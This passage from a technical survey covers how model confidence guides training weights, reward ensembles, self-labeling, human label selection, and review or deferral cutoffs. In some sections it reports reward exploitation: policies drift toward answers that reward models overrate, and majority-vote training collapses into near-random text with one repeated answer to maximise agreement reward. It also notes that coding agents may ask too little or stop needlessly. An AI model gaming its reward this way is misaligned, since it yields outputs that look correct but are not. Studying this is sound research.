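Part of the conflict comes from the source of the training text. In SFT, someone else wrote the text, so it can contradict a confident model, and the developer has to decide which to trust. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote the answer itself, so such contradictions are rare, and the reward indicates whether the answer was right. A rule that works for one therefore has no clear justification in the other.

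The conflict between encouraging uncertain answers and discounting them is harder to resolve. An uncertain token may be the point where a better solution branches off, or it may be noise, and entropy is high in both cases. The experiments don't show which is more common, since the discount was no better than equal weights and the evidence for encouragement comes mostly from one clean comparison. A developer should therefore start from a failure they have observed. If general ability drops during SFT, EAFT is worth trying. If samples become too alike in RLVR, making fewer updates per batch is a simpler first step than any entropy rule.

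### Discounting an uncertain reward

When no automatic check exists, a reward model scores the answers, and its own uncertainty becomes important. Training looks for answers with high scores, so it tends to find those that the reward model overrates. A common defense is to train several reward models and subtract a penalty for disagreement:

$$\tilde r=\bar r-\lambda s,$$

where $\bar r$ is the average score, $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores and $\lambda$ sets the penalty.

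Suppose four reward models score one answer 7.2, 7.0, 6.8 and 7.0, and another 12, 9, 5 and 6. The averages are 7 and 8, so without a penalty the second answer ranks higher. The standard deviations are 0.14 and 2.74. Subtracting $\lambda$ times the standard deviation from each average, with $\lambda=1$, gives 6.86 and 5.26, so the first answer ranks higher. The ranking changes once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.38, so a developer needs to tune $\lambda$ as carefully as any fixed penalty.

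GRPO can cancel the discount for uncertainty when it normalizes rewards within a group. If all eight answers to a question about children's drug doses have the same uncertainty, each loses the same amount of reward, and their advantages don't change. Normalization also cancels the effect of multiplying all eight rewards by the same fraction. To train less on a question where the reward models are generally unsure, a developer has to reduce the question's weight after normalization.

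Any test of the discount should compare it with two simpler methods. Comparing it with the plain average of the reward models shows how much of the gain comes from using several of them, and comparing it with a single reward model and a tuned KL penalty shows whether keeping the model near its starting point works as well. The discount favors familiar answers, since reward models tend to disagree about unusual ones, including good ones. It also doesn't protect against errors that all the reward models share.

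### What to log during training

Average entropy is the first thing to record, in absolute terms and on a fixed set of prompts. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, it fell from 0.366 to 0.018 under plain GRPO with four updates per batch. A fall like this is a warning, and so is a steady rise, as happened with the constant coefficient of 0.002. The model is nearly certain about most tokens, so a separate average for the most uncertain 20% will show changes that are hard to see in the overall average.

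However, entropy can't stand in for performance, because its rank correlation with accuracy across their runs was 0.42 on the 2024 AIME and −0.89 on a programming test. The log should therefore also include accuracy on held-out tasks, some of them unrelated to the training, the share of questions with at least one right answer among many samples, and the gap in average log-probability between right and wrong answers. In their experiments, GRPO raised both averages and narrowed the gap, which makes a confidence signal less useful to any later effort rule.

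A developer should also check the weights by recording their average, how many are close to zero and how many answers the rule affects. Chawla and colleagues logged these figures for their selective rule. In the larger model, the rule applied no discount at three of the seven steps they list, so it couldn't have produced any benefit at those steps.

When a rule weakens updates on tokens where the model is confident, someone should regularly read a random sample of the tokens with the smallest weights and decide whether the model or the training example was right. If the example is usually right, the rule is slowing the correction of the model's errors. When the reward is discounted for uncertainty, people should rate a sample of answers at each checkpoint. If the reward models' scores keep rising while the human ratings don't, the discount is too weak or the reward models share a mistake.

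A developer can test whether uncertainty is contributing anything with a short parallel run that randomly shuffles the uncertainty-based weights among the tokens or answers in each batch. If the shuffled run does equally well, the benefit comes from the overall strength of the updates, and a single well-chosen number could replace the weighting rule.

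## Choosing what to augment and what the model may label itself

A developer can also use a model's confidence to choose what goes into its training data. *Data augmentation* adds altered or newly generated examples whose labels follow from how they were made, such as a reworded question that keeps its answer. *Self-labeling* trains the model on its own answers to unlabeled inputs.

In augmentation, the model trains on more copies, or harder versions, of cases where its confidence is low. In self-labeling, the developer accepts the model's high-confidence answers as labels without human review. A bad confidence signal wastes effort on the wrong cases in augmentation, but it does more harm in self-labeling because confident errors become training data.

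### Generating examples around uncertain cases

A simple effort rule for augmentation appears in *Uncertainty-Aware Generative Oversampling Using an Entropy-Guided Conditional Variational Autoencoder* (2025), which generates extra examples of rare classes. It picks the real example to imitate with probability

$$P(x_i)\propto(1+H_i)^{\gamma},$$

where $H_i$ is the entropy in the neighborhood of example $i$. With $\gamma=2$, an example with an entropy of 0.69 is 2.9 times as likely to be picked as one with an entropy of 0, so the rule favors hard cases without dropping easy ones. *Preserve the Hard, Regenerate the Rest* (2026) works within a single image. It keeps the regions where the model is most uncertain, such as the boundary between a wall and a fence, and generates new surroundings for them.

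A version for language models, *Self-Improving LLM Agents at Test-Time* (2025), uses each uncertain input as a seed in a prompt that generates several similar questions with answers, then trains on them. The answers are the weak point, because if the model that was unsure of the original question also writes them, it is labeling its own training data in the area where its labels are least reliable.

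*Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice* (Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2025) avoids that problem because each image's label comes from the prompt that generated it. The paper trains image classifiers entirely on generated images. A text-to-image model generates a starting set from the class names, for example 130,000 images of 100 kinds of object. The classifier trains on these until its accuracy on real, labeled images stops improving. The generator then makes new images that are hard for the current classifier, training resumes on the enlarged set, and the cycle repeats.

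The generator makes an image by removing noise in many small steps. At each step, the method estimates the finished image $\hat x_0$, computes the classifier's entropy on it, and adjusts the direction $s_t$ in which the generator would normally change the noisy image $x_t$:

$$\tilde s_t=s_t+\omega\,\nabla_{x_t}H\bigl(f(\hat x_0)\bigr).$$

Here $f$ gives the classifier's probabilities and $\omega$ sets the strength of the guidance. With $\omega=0$, this is ordinary image generation.

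On the 100-class task, the method needed 400,000 images to match the best accuracy from a fixed set of 3 million. With 1,000 classes, training on 640,000 images gave higher accuracy than a fixed set of 13 million. Generated images were still much less effective than real ones. In a longer run, a classifier trained on 9.1 million generated images reached 55.1% accuracy, while one trained on 1.3 million photographs reached 82.6%.

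Accuracy fell when the guidance was too strong, which Askari-Hemmat and colleagues attribute to harmful outliers. An image pushed far enough toward uncertainty may no longer show the object in its label. They also report that hard images had been easier for the classifier before being added to the training set, and conclude that difficulty changes during training. But they tracked images that the classifier got wrong at the time of addition, so the error rate at that point was 100% by construction and could not have been higher earlier.

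### Whether the aim matters

An uncertainty rule changes both where the new examples go and how unevenly they are spread, so beating random selection doesn't prove that the uncertainty signal helped. Dobhal and Singh (2026), in *Concentration, Not Uncertainty*, separated the two effects in a model that outlines camouflaged animals. They sorted 4,040 unlabeled photographs into 75 clusters, measured the model's uncertainty in each, and gave the uncertain clusters a larger share of 1,000 generated images. Across eight runs per condition, this allocation beat random selection by 0.0024 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than the 0.0069 needed to stand out from the variation between runs.

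They then kept the same uneven split but changed which clusters got the large shares. The results did not measurably change when they shuffled the uncertainty scores, reversed them so that the most confident clusters got the most images, or replaced them with the model's true errors on the test set. A later analysis found that the targeted images did improve the accuracy of the outlines on one of the two model architectures, but the reversed allocation improved it just as much.

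This result doesn't rule out uncertainty-guided augmentation in general. Only about a fifth of the variation in error lay between clusters, and the generator could change only the backgrounds, so even perfect targeting could have helped only a little. Deliberate Practice shapes each image individually, and in a separate test its guided images improved the classifier more than the same number of unguided ones. Guiding the images by a different classifier's uncertainty would show whether the improvement depends on the learner's own uncertainty or whether unusual images would help any classifier.

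Dobhal and Singh looked at three other recent systems that choose how to divide a generation budget, and found no control that divided it just as unevenly. Such comparisons also seem to be missing for language models, so the shuffling test for training weights is worth running here too.

### Accepting confident predictions as labels

FixMatch (2020) trains image classifiers by combining augmentation with self-labeling. The model classifies a slightly altered copy of an unlabeled image, such as a flipped one. If the probability of the most likely class reaches a cutoff, typically 0.95, that class becomes the label for a heavily distorted copy of the image. Otherwise, the method ignores the image. A fixed cutoff accepts few examples of hard classes, so successors such as FlexMatch lower it for classes that the model is learning slowly.

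Mukherjee and Awadallah (2020) applied self-labeling to text in *Uncertainty-aware Self-training for Few-shot Text Classification*. They fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, on 30 labeled examples per class and used another 30 per class for validation. They measured uncertainty by how much the model's predictions disagreed across runs with random parts of the model switched off, as Liu, Benjamin and Zador later did. The table gives average accuracy on five datasets.

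| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 30 labels per class | 80.85% |
| Plus self-labeled texts chosen at random | 87.34% |
| Plus mostly uncertain self-labeled texts | 90.02% |
| Plus mostly confident self-labeled texts | 91.00% |
| All available human labels | 93.73% |

With 20 labels per class, the best version reached 89.27%. The two selective versions also balanced the classes and gave more weight to labels on which the runs agreed, so comparing them with the random version doesn't isolate the effect of selection. The fairer comparison is between choosing confident texts and choosing uncertain ones, and confident texts did better by only one point. This is the opposite of the usual result in active learning, because uncertain texts are useful when a person labels them, but the model often labels them incorrectly.

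Tasks with numerical answers need a different cutoff. In *Uncertainty Estimation and Reduction of Pre-trained Models for Text Regression*, Wang, Beck and colleagues (2022) had models rate how similar two sentences are from 0 to 5. They accepted a rating if its predicted standard deviation was below the average for ratings near the two ends of the scale, where the models were usually accurate.

### Agreement as the only reward

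Language models can label their own data during reinforcement learning. The model answers a question several times, and each answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches the most common answer and 0 if it doesn't. A related method rewards low entropy directly. In both cases, the model's confidence replaces the automatic check used in RLVR.

Rewarding the majority answer can work well at first. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way with 32 answers per question. On two sets of math problems, the majority reward matched the peak accuracy of training with the correct answers. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, it reached about 75% of the final performance of training with the correct answers, peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. The model ended up writing nearly random text followed by the same final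 answer to almost every question, which earns the highest possible reward because identical answers always agree.

Even before such a collapse, the reward mostly strengthens what the model already prefers. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive the effect of one ideal update. If the majority answer has probability $p$ and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the current model, the new probability is

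$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}.$$

With $\beta=1$, the probability of a majority answer that starts at 0.40 rises to 0.64, 0.83 and 0.93 over three updates, whether or not the answer is right. Real updates raise it by less. When He and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model on 25 math problems, one at a time, with a reward for low entropy, its most likely answer changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong on only three. On the other 22, the model became more confident in its first answer.

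They also compared five rewards based on confidence or agreement, and with each one accuracy rose and then fell. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer led to very short answers, and rewarding low entropy led to repetition. Majority voting was among the slowest to degrade, but training collapsed after about 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings.

In runs of 600 steps each, training was stable on 32 or 128 problems but collapsed on 512 or more. Small sets were safe even when the labels were bad. When He et al. trained on 32 problems for which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong, accuracy still improved on two other math tests. An early rise in test accuracy is therefore not evidence that the labels are right.

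### Why uncertain problems are the risky ones

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) offers an explanation for the effect of dataset size. Some parameters affect only one problem, while others push the answers to all problems in the same direction. With $N$ problems, each problem's own parameters get about $1/N$ of the training, but the shared ones get all of it. A larger set therefore gives a small shared bias more time to grow before the model settles on separate answers. In Ding's model with two possible answers and three samples per problem, this bias grows while the preferred answer's typical probability is below about 79% and shrinks above that.

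Ding tested this in a small Transformer that compared sums of digits. A version built without the shared direction never collapsed, and adding a strong shared direction back made nearly every run collapse. But the theory underestimated the risk of collapse for confident models. In one setting where it predicted almost none, 17 of 42 runs collapsed.

The explanation fits an experiment by Shafayat and colleagues, who kept only the third of DAPO problems on which the model's answers agreed most. This prevented collapse for three passes through the data. An effort rule that directs self-labeling toward uncertain problems would instead favor those on which the answers agree least.

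R-Zero does something close to this. One model writes questions, and another trains on the majority vote of its own answers. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) gives the question writer's reward as

$$r=1-2\left|p-\tfrac12\right|,$$

where $p$ is the probability of the other model's most common answer. The reward is 1 at $p=0.5$ and 0.2 at $p=0.9$. If agreement were perfectly calibrated, half the labels would be wrong at the point where the reward is highest. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that R-Zero's label accuracy fell from 79% to 63% as training went on. In VisPlay, a similar system for images, it fell from 72% to 61% over three rounds.

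### Preventing collapse without correcting errors

A bonus for rare answers can stop a model from settling on one answer. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, add $-c\ln(n/G)$ to the reward of an answer that appears $n$ times among $G$ samples. Suppose seven of eight samples agree. The majority answer earns $1+c\ln(8/7)$ and the other earns $c\ln 8$, so the rare answer gets the higher reward when

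$$c>\frac{1}{\ln 7}\approx0.514.$$

In their experiments, at most 2% of problems collapsed onto one answer when they added a bonus with $c=0.6$ before GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, compared with 62% to 77% when they added it afterward.

The experiment used 128 math problems, chosen so that the model's initial majority answer was wrong on half of them. After training with the bonus, the model found a right answer among 32 samples on 71.0% of problems, compared with 56.1% after training without it. But single answers were right only 36.5% of the time with the bonus, compared with 48.1% without it and 35.4% before training. When a separate reward model chose the best of 32 answers, accuracy was highest before training, at 60.3%, followed by 56.9% with the bonus and 52.6% without it.

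Hwang and Hwang prove for a simplified model that a bonus treating all answers alike can't change which answer is most likely. The bonus keeps the right answer available, but something else has to identify it. Ding found a related limit in the small Transformer, where a bonus that kept the two answers balanced across problems stopped the model from always giving the same one. Accuracy still fell to chance because the answers came to follow a pattern unrelated to the task.

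### How errors confirm themselves

Suppose a model sorts customer messages and the developer accepts its label when its confidence is at least 90%. It labels 1,000 messages with 92% confidence, and 920 of the labels are right, so it is perfectly calibrated on them. The 80 errors are systematic because the model labels requests to cancel after a double charge as "billing".

The model now trains on all 1,000 labels. Suppose this changes none of its answers but multiplies the odds it assigns to each one by eight. Its confidence rises from 92% to 98.9%, on wrong labels as well as right ones. The model had also labeled another 500 messages with 80% confidence, too low for the developer to accept, and 100 of those labels were wrong. If the same change carries over to these messages, the model's confidence rises to 97.0% and the developer accepts those labels too.

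| Stage | Accepted labels | Wrong | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1,000 | 80 (8%) | 92.0% |
| After one round | 1,000 | 80 (8%) | 98.9% |
| After accepting more | 1,500 | 180 (12%) | 98.3% |

The cutoff is still 90%, but it now accepts a group of labels that are right only 80% of the time. Real training would also correct some errors, as the gains in Mukherjee and Awadallah's experiment show. It corrects scattered mistakes more easily than consistent ones, because the correct labels on similar messages outweigh a scattered mistake.

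### Checks that reveal it

The most direct check is a random audit of accepted labels by reviewers who can't see the model's answers. Reviewers should audit each new batch separately. In the example, the first batch has 8% errors and the second has 20%, and checking about 130 labels from each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Comparing the whole accepted set before and after adding the second batch would take nearly 900 checks each time, because the overall error rate rises only from 8% to 12%.

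A held-out labeled set also helps. If average confidence on it rises between rounds but accuracy doesn't, the model is reinforcing its own errors. The set can be small: Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems, and stopping where accuracy on them was highest kept performance on the other tests near its peak. Mukherjee and Awadallah also needed a validation set to decide when to stop, because some of their models got worse in later rounds.

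A parallel run with frozen labels shows whether updating the labels helps. When Shafayat and colleagues took all the majority labels from the original model and never changed them, training was more stable and accuracy was about as good. Frozen labels keep their original errors, but the model can't add new ones. *Co-rewarding* (2025) similarly takes the reward from a different view of the data or from a source separate from the current model.

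Some warning signs don't require correct answers, such as a growing share of questions with the same final answer, or model-assigned labels that never change between rounds while confidence rises. He et al. propose counting the steps before a model collapses under the majority reward. This measure does require correct answers, although they describe it as needing none, because they define collapse by how often the majority reward matches the true one. Label-free signs can also miss a collapse. For example, Ding's Transformer kept its answers balanced while its accuracy fell to chance.

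## Deciding which cases people label or review

When a model's own labels aren't reliable enough, a person has to supply or check them. This happens in training, when people label examples, and after release, when people review a model's outputs or an agent stops to ask its user.

### A cutoff based on costs

Suppose a review costs $r$, an error that nobody catches costs $L$, and reviewers catch a share $d$ of the errors they see. If the model is calibrated, leaving an answer with confidence $p$ alone has an expected cost of $(1-p)L$. Reviewing it costs $r$, plus $(1-d)(1-p)L$ for the errors the reviewer misses. Review is therefore cheaper when

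$$r+(1-d)(1-p)L<(1-p)L,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p<1-\frac{r}{dL}.$$

With $r=2$, $L=50$ and $d=0.8$, the cutoff is 0.95. The cutoff follows Chow's rule with a rejection cost of $r/(dL)$. If $r$ is greater than $dL$, the cutoff is below zero and no case is worth reviewing.

The formula assumes that reviewers never change a right answer to a wrong one. If they do this to a share $f$ of the right answers they see, review pays only when

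$$d(1-p)L>r+fpL.$$

With $f=0.02$, the cutoff in the example falls from 0.95 to about 0.93.

Now suppose the model is overconfident by 0.1, so that answers with a stated confidence of 0.97 are right only 87% of the time. The rule does not send these answers to a person. The table shows the costs for 1,000 of them.

| Model | Errors | Cost without review | Cost with review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 30 | 1,500 | 2,300 |
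| Overconfident by 0.1 | 130 | 6,500 | 3,300 |

Skipping the review saves 800 if the model is calibrated and loses 3,200 if it is overconfident. The developer should review everything the overconfident model produces, because even answers with a stated confidence of 1, the maximum, are right at most 90% of the time, and the true cutoff for skipping review is 95%.

Underconfidence does less harm than overconfidence. If answers that are right 97% of the time have a stated confidence of 0.87, the developer reviews them unnecessarily and wastes 800 per 1,000 answers. An unnecessary review wastes at most $r$, or 2 here, but skipping a needed one can lose up to $dL-r$, or 38. A developer who doubts the calibration should therefore set the cutoff too high rather than too low.

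With a fixed review budget, the cutoff is wherever the budget runs out, but the loss an error would cause still affects which answers to review first. Each review is worth $d(1-p)L$, so the least confident answer isn't always the best one to check. If an uncaught error causes a loss of 500 in a medical answer and 20 in a billing answer, the expected loss is 50 for a medical answer at 0.9 confidence and 8 for a billing answer at 0.6.

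### Which comparisons need a human label

In preference training, people can mark the better answer in each pair, or another language model can judge the pairs for much less money. An obvious rule is to give people the comparisons on which the judge is least confident.

A judge's confidence does help to predict its mistakes. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CAMEL*, trained a 14-billion-parameter judge that names the better answer, A or B, in a single token. Its confidence is

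$$c=\left|\ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\right|.$$

If $c$ is below 5, meaning the judge gives its choice less than about a 99.3% chance, the judge writes a short reflection and decides again. Across three benchmarks, its average accuracy was 76.8% without reflection, 81.1% with this rule and 82.9% when it always reflected. The rule kept about 70% of the gain from always reflecting. The missing 1.8 points come from comparisons where the judge was confident but reflection would have helped.

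That experiment used extra computation on the uncertain comparisons, so it doesn't show whether people would have judged them better. A human label is useful only if it is likely to differ from the judge's. The judge may have low confidence because the two answers are equally good, in which case a person's choice adds little, or it may have high confidence and still be wrong about what people want. *Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda et al., 2025) therefore divides comparisons between people and AI judges by predicting the value of a human label instead of using the judge's confidence.

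Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, use the same division of labor and give a simple formula for that value. A small model predicts the probability $\hat p$ that a particular person prefers answer A to answer B. Three larger models make their own predictions, with an average of $\mu$. If the larger models are right, the expected Brier loss of the small model's label is

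$$s=\mu(1-\hat p)^2+(1-\mu)\hat p^2.$$

A human label removes this loss, so comparisons with a high $s$ go to people first.

| Small model, $\hat p$ | Larger models, $\mu$ | Value of a human label, $s$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.65 |

A rule based on the small model's entropy would send the middle comparison to a person and leave the last one alone. The formula does the opposite, because the larger models' predictions suggest that the small model is confidently wrong about the last one. However, the formula needs predictions from the larger models for every comparison, and it can't detect a mistake that they share.

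### Whose preferences the labels represent

When people's preferences differ, the choice of which comparisons to label also affects whose preferences the training data describes accurately. Ding and colleagues tested this on collections of synthetic personas from different regions, each with a written profile and known preferences. The selection rules could obtain true labels for 20% of the comparisons, and the small model's predictions served as labels for the rest. For each persona, the researchers measured label accuracy as one minus the average Brier loss. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, for all personas and then for the tenth with the lowest accuracy.

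| Collection | Random | Entropy | Value of a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 85.53 / 81.81 | 86.75 / 81.83 | 90.38 / 87.53 |
| Asia | 85.04 / 81.65 | 86.18 / 82.26 | 89.84 / 87.06 |
| North America | 85.53 / 82.29 | 86.76 / 82.47 | 90.22 / 87.81 |
| Europe | 85.23 / 82.25 | 86.43 / 82.21 | 90.08 / 87.06 |

Choosing by entropy improved the average by more than a point over random selection in every collection, but it barely helped the worst-served tenth of personas and in Europe left them very slightly worse off. This is probably because the small model was often confidently wrong about these personas. Choosing by the estimated value of a label improved both the average and the result for the worst-served tenth by about five points.

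A developer can also set priorities openly. In the method of Ding and colleagues, the priority of a comparison is roughly

$$s\times w_i\times(U_i+0.5)^{\rho-1},$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of persona $i$, $U_i$ is the current accuracy of that persona's labels and $\rho$ sets how much the rule favors the badly served. At $\rho=1$ the last factor disappears. At $\rho=-5$, a persona with an accuracy of 0.77 counts about 1.6 times as much as one with 0.87.

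Doubling the weight of a randomly chosen tenth of the personas raised the accuracy of their labels by 9 to 10 points at $\rho=1$. That tenth then received over a third of the human labels, and accuracy fell both on average across all personas and for the worst-served tenth. Lowering $\rho$ to −5 recovered part of that loss.

The choice of priorities mattered much less once a model had trained on the labels. Under the setting that favored both the chosen group and the badly served, the method recovered 75% to 86% of the average gap between training only on AI labels and training only on true labels, while entropy recovered 40% to 49%. But in the two collections where the researchers varied the priorities, each measure of the trained model changed by at most 0.13 points across four settings. There is therefore strong evidence that allocation changes whose preferences the data represents, but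 weak evidence that it changes whom the trained model serves. Simulated personas also answer every query consistently, unlike real people.

### Which answers to compare

A developer also has to choose which two answers to a prompt the labeler will see. Active learning suggests choosing the pair whose outcome is hardest to predict. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) found that DPO produced a worse model with such pairs than with random pairs, although reward models trained on the hard-to-predict pairs did no worse.

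They had 30 open models answer each prompt and used an ensemble of small reward models to predict a score $r$ for every answer, along with its standard deviation $\sigma$. For answers $j$ and $k$, the highest plausible probability that $j$ wins is

$$\bar p=S\bigl((r_j+\beta\sigma_j)-(r_k-\beta\sigma_k)\bigr),$$

where $S$ is the sigmoid function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability, and $\beta$ sets the width of the range. Reversing the signs in front of $\beta$ gives the lowest plausible probability, $\underline p$. A method called InfoMax picks the pair with the largest gap between the two, $\bar p-\underline p$. DeltaUCB, which the researchers propose, picks the pair with the largest $\bar p$.

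Suppose $\beta=1$ and there are four answers, with scores of 2.0 ± 0.2, −1.0 ± 0.2, 1.0 ± 1.0 and 1.0 ± 1.0. InfoMax compares the last two, because the probability that one beats the other could be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.88. DeltaUCB compares the first two, because the probability that the first beats the second could be as high as 0.97. Uncertainty still affects DeltaUCB's choice. If the third answer had a standard deviation of 1.3, DeltaUCB would compare it with the second answer instead.

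A language model judged the chosen pairs in place of people. The researchers then used the labels to train an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table shows each model's gain over its starting point, on a scale from 0 to 1. The DPO model's gain is an average over four benchmarks.

| Pair selection | DPO model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
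| Most uncertain (InfoMax) | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Largest plausible gap (DeltaUCB) | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Random draws of a good and a bad answer (DRTS) | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| Fixed pair of a large and a small model | +0.137 | +0.100 |

DRTS, another new method, draws a plausible score for every answer from the ensemble's estimates, then pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. Training on 5,000 to 10,000 labeled pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB gave a better DPO model than training on 60,000 random pairs. The reduction in labels was smaller for reward models.

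These gains come mostly from comparing a good answer with a bad one. When two answers are about equally good, the label is close to random, so the uncertainty is partly aleatoric and DPO learns little from the label. The last row of the table supports this reading. The method there pairs answers from a 32-billion-parameter model and a 0.6-billion-parameter model of the same family and assumes the larger model's answer is better. It needs no labels or uncertainty estimates, yet it gave the best DPO model. It did badly for reward models, which seem to need more varied comparisons, and it did worse with two alternatives to DPO.

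Methods that try to find the best answer have a similar weakness, because they can succeed and still produce poor training data. Some statistical work, such as *Contextual Online Uncertainty-Aware Preference Learning for Human Feedback* (Lu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), aims to minimize regret, the shortfall from always choosing the best option. Melikidze and colleagues found that two methods with this aim often compared two strong answers, and that the resulting DPO models were worse than models trained on random pairs.

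The methods reduce only the number of labels, since the experiment still generated all 30 answers to every prompt before choosing two. The experiment also doesn't show how the methods would work with human labelers, who disagree with one another more than a single AI judge disagrees with itself.

### Reviewing by uncertainty or by risk

The same choice arises for live decisions in content moderation, where platforms have often sent moderators the comments with the highest toxicity scores. *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues, 2021) compared this with sending the most uncertain ones. If the model gives a comment a probability $s$ of being toxic, its uncertainty is $s(1-s)$, which is highest at $s=0.5$. Ranking by toxicity puts a comment with $s=0.98$ near the top, although the model is probably right about it. Its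 uncertainty is only about 0.02, compared with 0.25 for a comment with $s=0.5$.

The researchers measured the combined accuracy of the model and its moderators. If reviewers check a share $\alpha$ of the comments and the model is wrong on a share $E$ of those, then perfect reviewers raise the accuracy from $A$ to

$$A+\alpha E.$$

A model with 92.3% accuracy reaches 96.3% if reviewers check 10% of its decisions and 40% of those are wrong.

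They trained and tested versions of BERT on about 200,000 comments from Wikipedia discussions, and also tested them on a million comments from news sites. Reviewing by uncertainty raised $E$ by more than 30 percentage points. It raised the combined system's AUROC for toxicity by only about 0.01, but it added about 0.05 to the area under the precision-recall curve, which is more sensitive to how the system handles rare toxic comments. At every review budget from 0.1% to 20%, switching to uncertainty improved AUROC on the Wikipedia comments more than any change to the model did.

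At larger review budgets, the toxicity rule found more errors per review than the uncertainty rule. Kivlichan and colleagues attribute this to false alarms being more common than misses, so reviewing enough of the comments marked as toxic caught many errors. On the news sites, where only 2.5% of comments were toxic, the toxicity rule overtook the uncertainty rule at a smaller budget. Even when the toxicity rule found more errors, the combined AUROC was higher with the uncertainty rule.

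The experiment assumed that moderators are always right. If they catch a share $d$ of the errors and spoil a share $f$ of the right decisions, the accuracy becomes

$$A+\alpha\bigl(dE-f(1-E)\bigr).$$

With $d=0.8$ and $f=0.05$, the model in the example reaches 95.2% instead of 96.3%. If fewer than about 6% of the reviewed decisions were wrong, the moderators would lower its accuracy.

Ranking by uncertainty also treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. In cancer screening, they are not. Let $s$ be the probability of cancer, $L_m$ the cost of a miss and $L_f$ the cost of a false alarm. If a program acts on the cheaper of the two automatic decisions, a person should read the scan when

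$$\min\bigl(sL_m,\,(1-s)L_f\bigr)>\frac{r}{d}.$$

With $r=1$, $d=0.9$ and both costs at 10, people should read scans with a risk between 11% and 89%, which are the uncertain ones. If a miss costs 1,000 instead, the range is 0.1% to 89%. If only a doctor may call a patient back, the upper limit disappears, so radiologists should read every scan above a very low risk.

*Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* (Allegretto) describes a prospective breast-screening study that used a rule of this kind. The AI system removed low-risk scans, and radiologists read about a third of the total. The program detected 15% more cancers and recalled nearly 15% more women for further tests, so about the same share of those recalled had cancer. This is stronger evidence than a simulation with perfect reviewers, but it supports sorting by risk and doesn't show that sorting by uncertainty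 would work as well.

### Learning when clinicians do better

A cutoff on the model's confidence assumes that reviewers are about equally good at every case. CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow) does not make this assumption. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes it as a separate system that uses a diagnostic model's confidence score to decide whether to rely on the model or hand the case to a clinician. To learn from a past case, it needs only the model's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis.

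These records show where the model is more accurate and where clinicians are. Suppose that in one range of confidence scores the model is right 70% of the time and clinicians 85%, while in a lower range the model is right 60% of the time and clinicians 55%. A simple cutoff would send cases in the lower range to clinicians first, even though the model does better on them. A rule learned from both sets of results would send clinicians only the cases in the upper range.

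Google DeepMind (2023) reported that CoDoC reduced false positives by 25% and clinicians' workload by 66% on a large set of British mammograms, without missing more cancers than the usual system of two readers. In tuberculosis screening, it reduced false positives by 5% to 15% with three of five commercial AI systems, so the benefit depends on the diagnostic model.

Google DeepMind describes the settings as hypothetical. The clinicians' opinions came from ordinary work, in which they read easy and hard cases together. If CoDoC sent them only the hard ones, they might read more carefully or tire sooner, and the records CoDoC learned from would no longer describe how they read. A hospital would therefore need to keep collecting clinicians' opinions on some cases CoDoC would normally handle alone, also as a random audit.

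### How often agents stop to ask

An AI agent working on a long task can decide for itself which cases need a person's input by stopping to ask the user. The data on this comes mostly from programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. It also asked more often than users interrupted it. According to the software company Cosmic, Claude Code asked questions in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, and users interrupted it in 7.1%.

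Asking more on harder tasks is weak evidence that the agent's questions follow its uncertainty. Anthropic warns that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. Some stops also don't depend on uncertainty, since an agent without a password has to stop however confident it is. Of all stops, 35% offered a choice between approaches, 13% were to clarify a vague request, 12% were to get passwords or access, and 11% were to get approval.

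Data from outside the company suggests that agents ask too little. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions that programmers agreed to share, about 69% of which used Claude Code. It reports that agents rarely stopped to ask for clarification. Users interrupted in 4.5% of turns and pushed back in 45.7%, often to correct the agent or report a failure. Some of this pushback presumably concerned decisions that the agent could have asked about. But many complaints were probably about plain mistakes, and these programmers are early adopters who may be unusually demanding.

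A question is worth asking only if the answer would change something. The cutoff formula applies here too, with $r$ as the burden of interrupting the user and $L$ as the burden of redoing the work after a wrong guess. $L$ is close to zero when an agent is unsure what to name a variable, but large when it is unsure whether deleting an account should also delete the customer's invoices. *CONTRA* (2026) applies this to coding agents by having them ask only about choices that would change the program's behavior, which it identifies partly by running code. In tests with four different agents, this method selected the right questions better than the existing approaches did.

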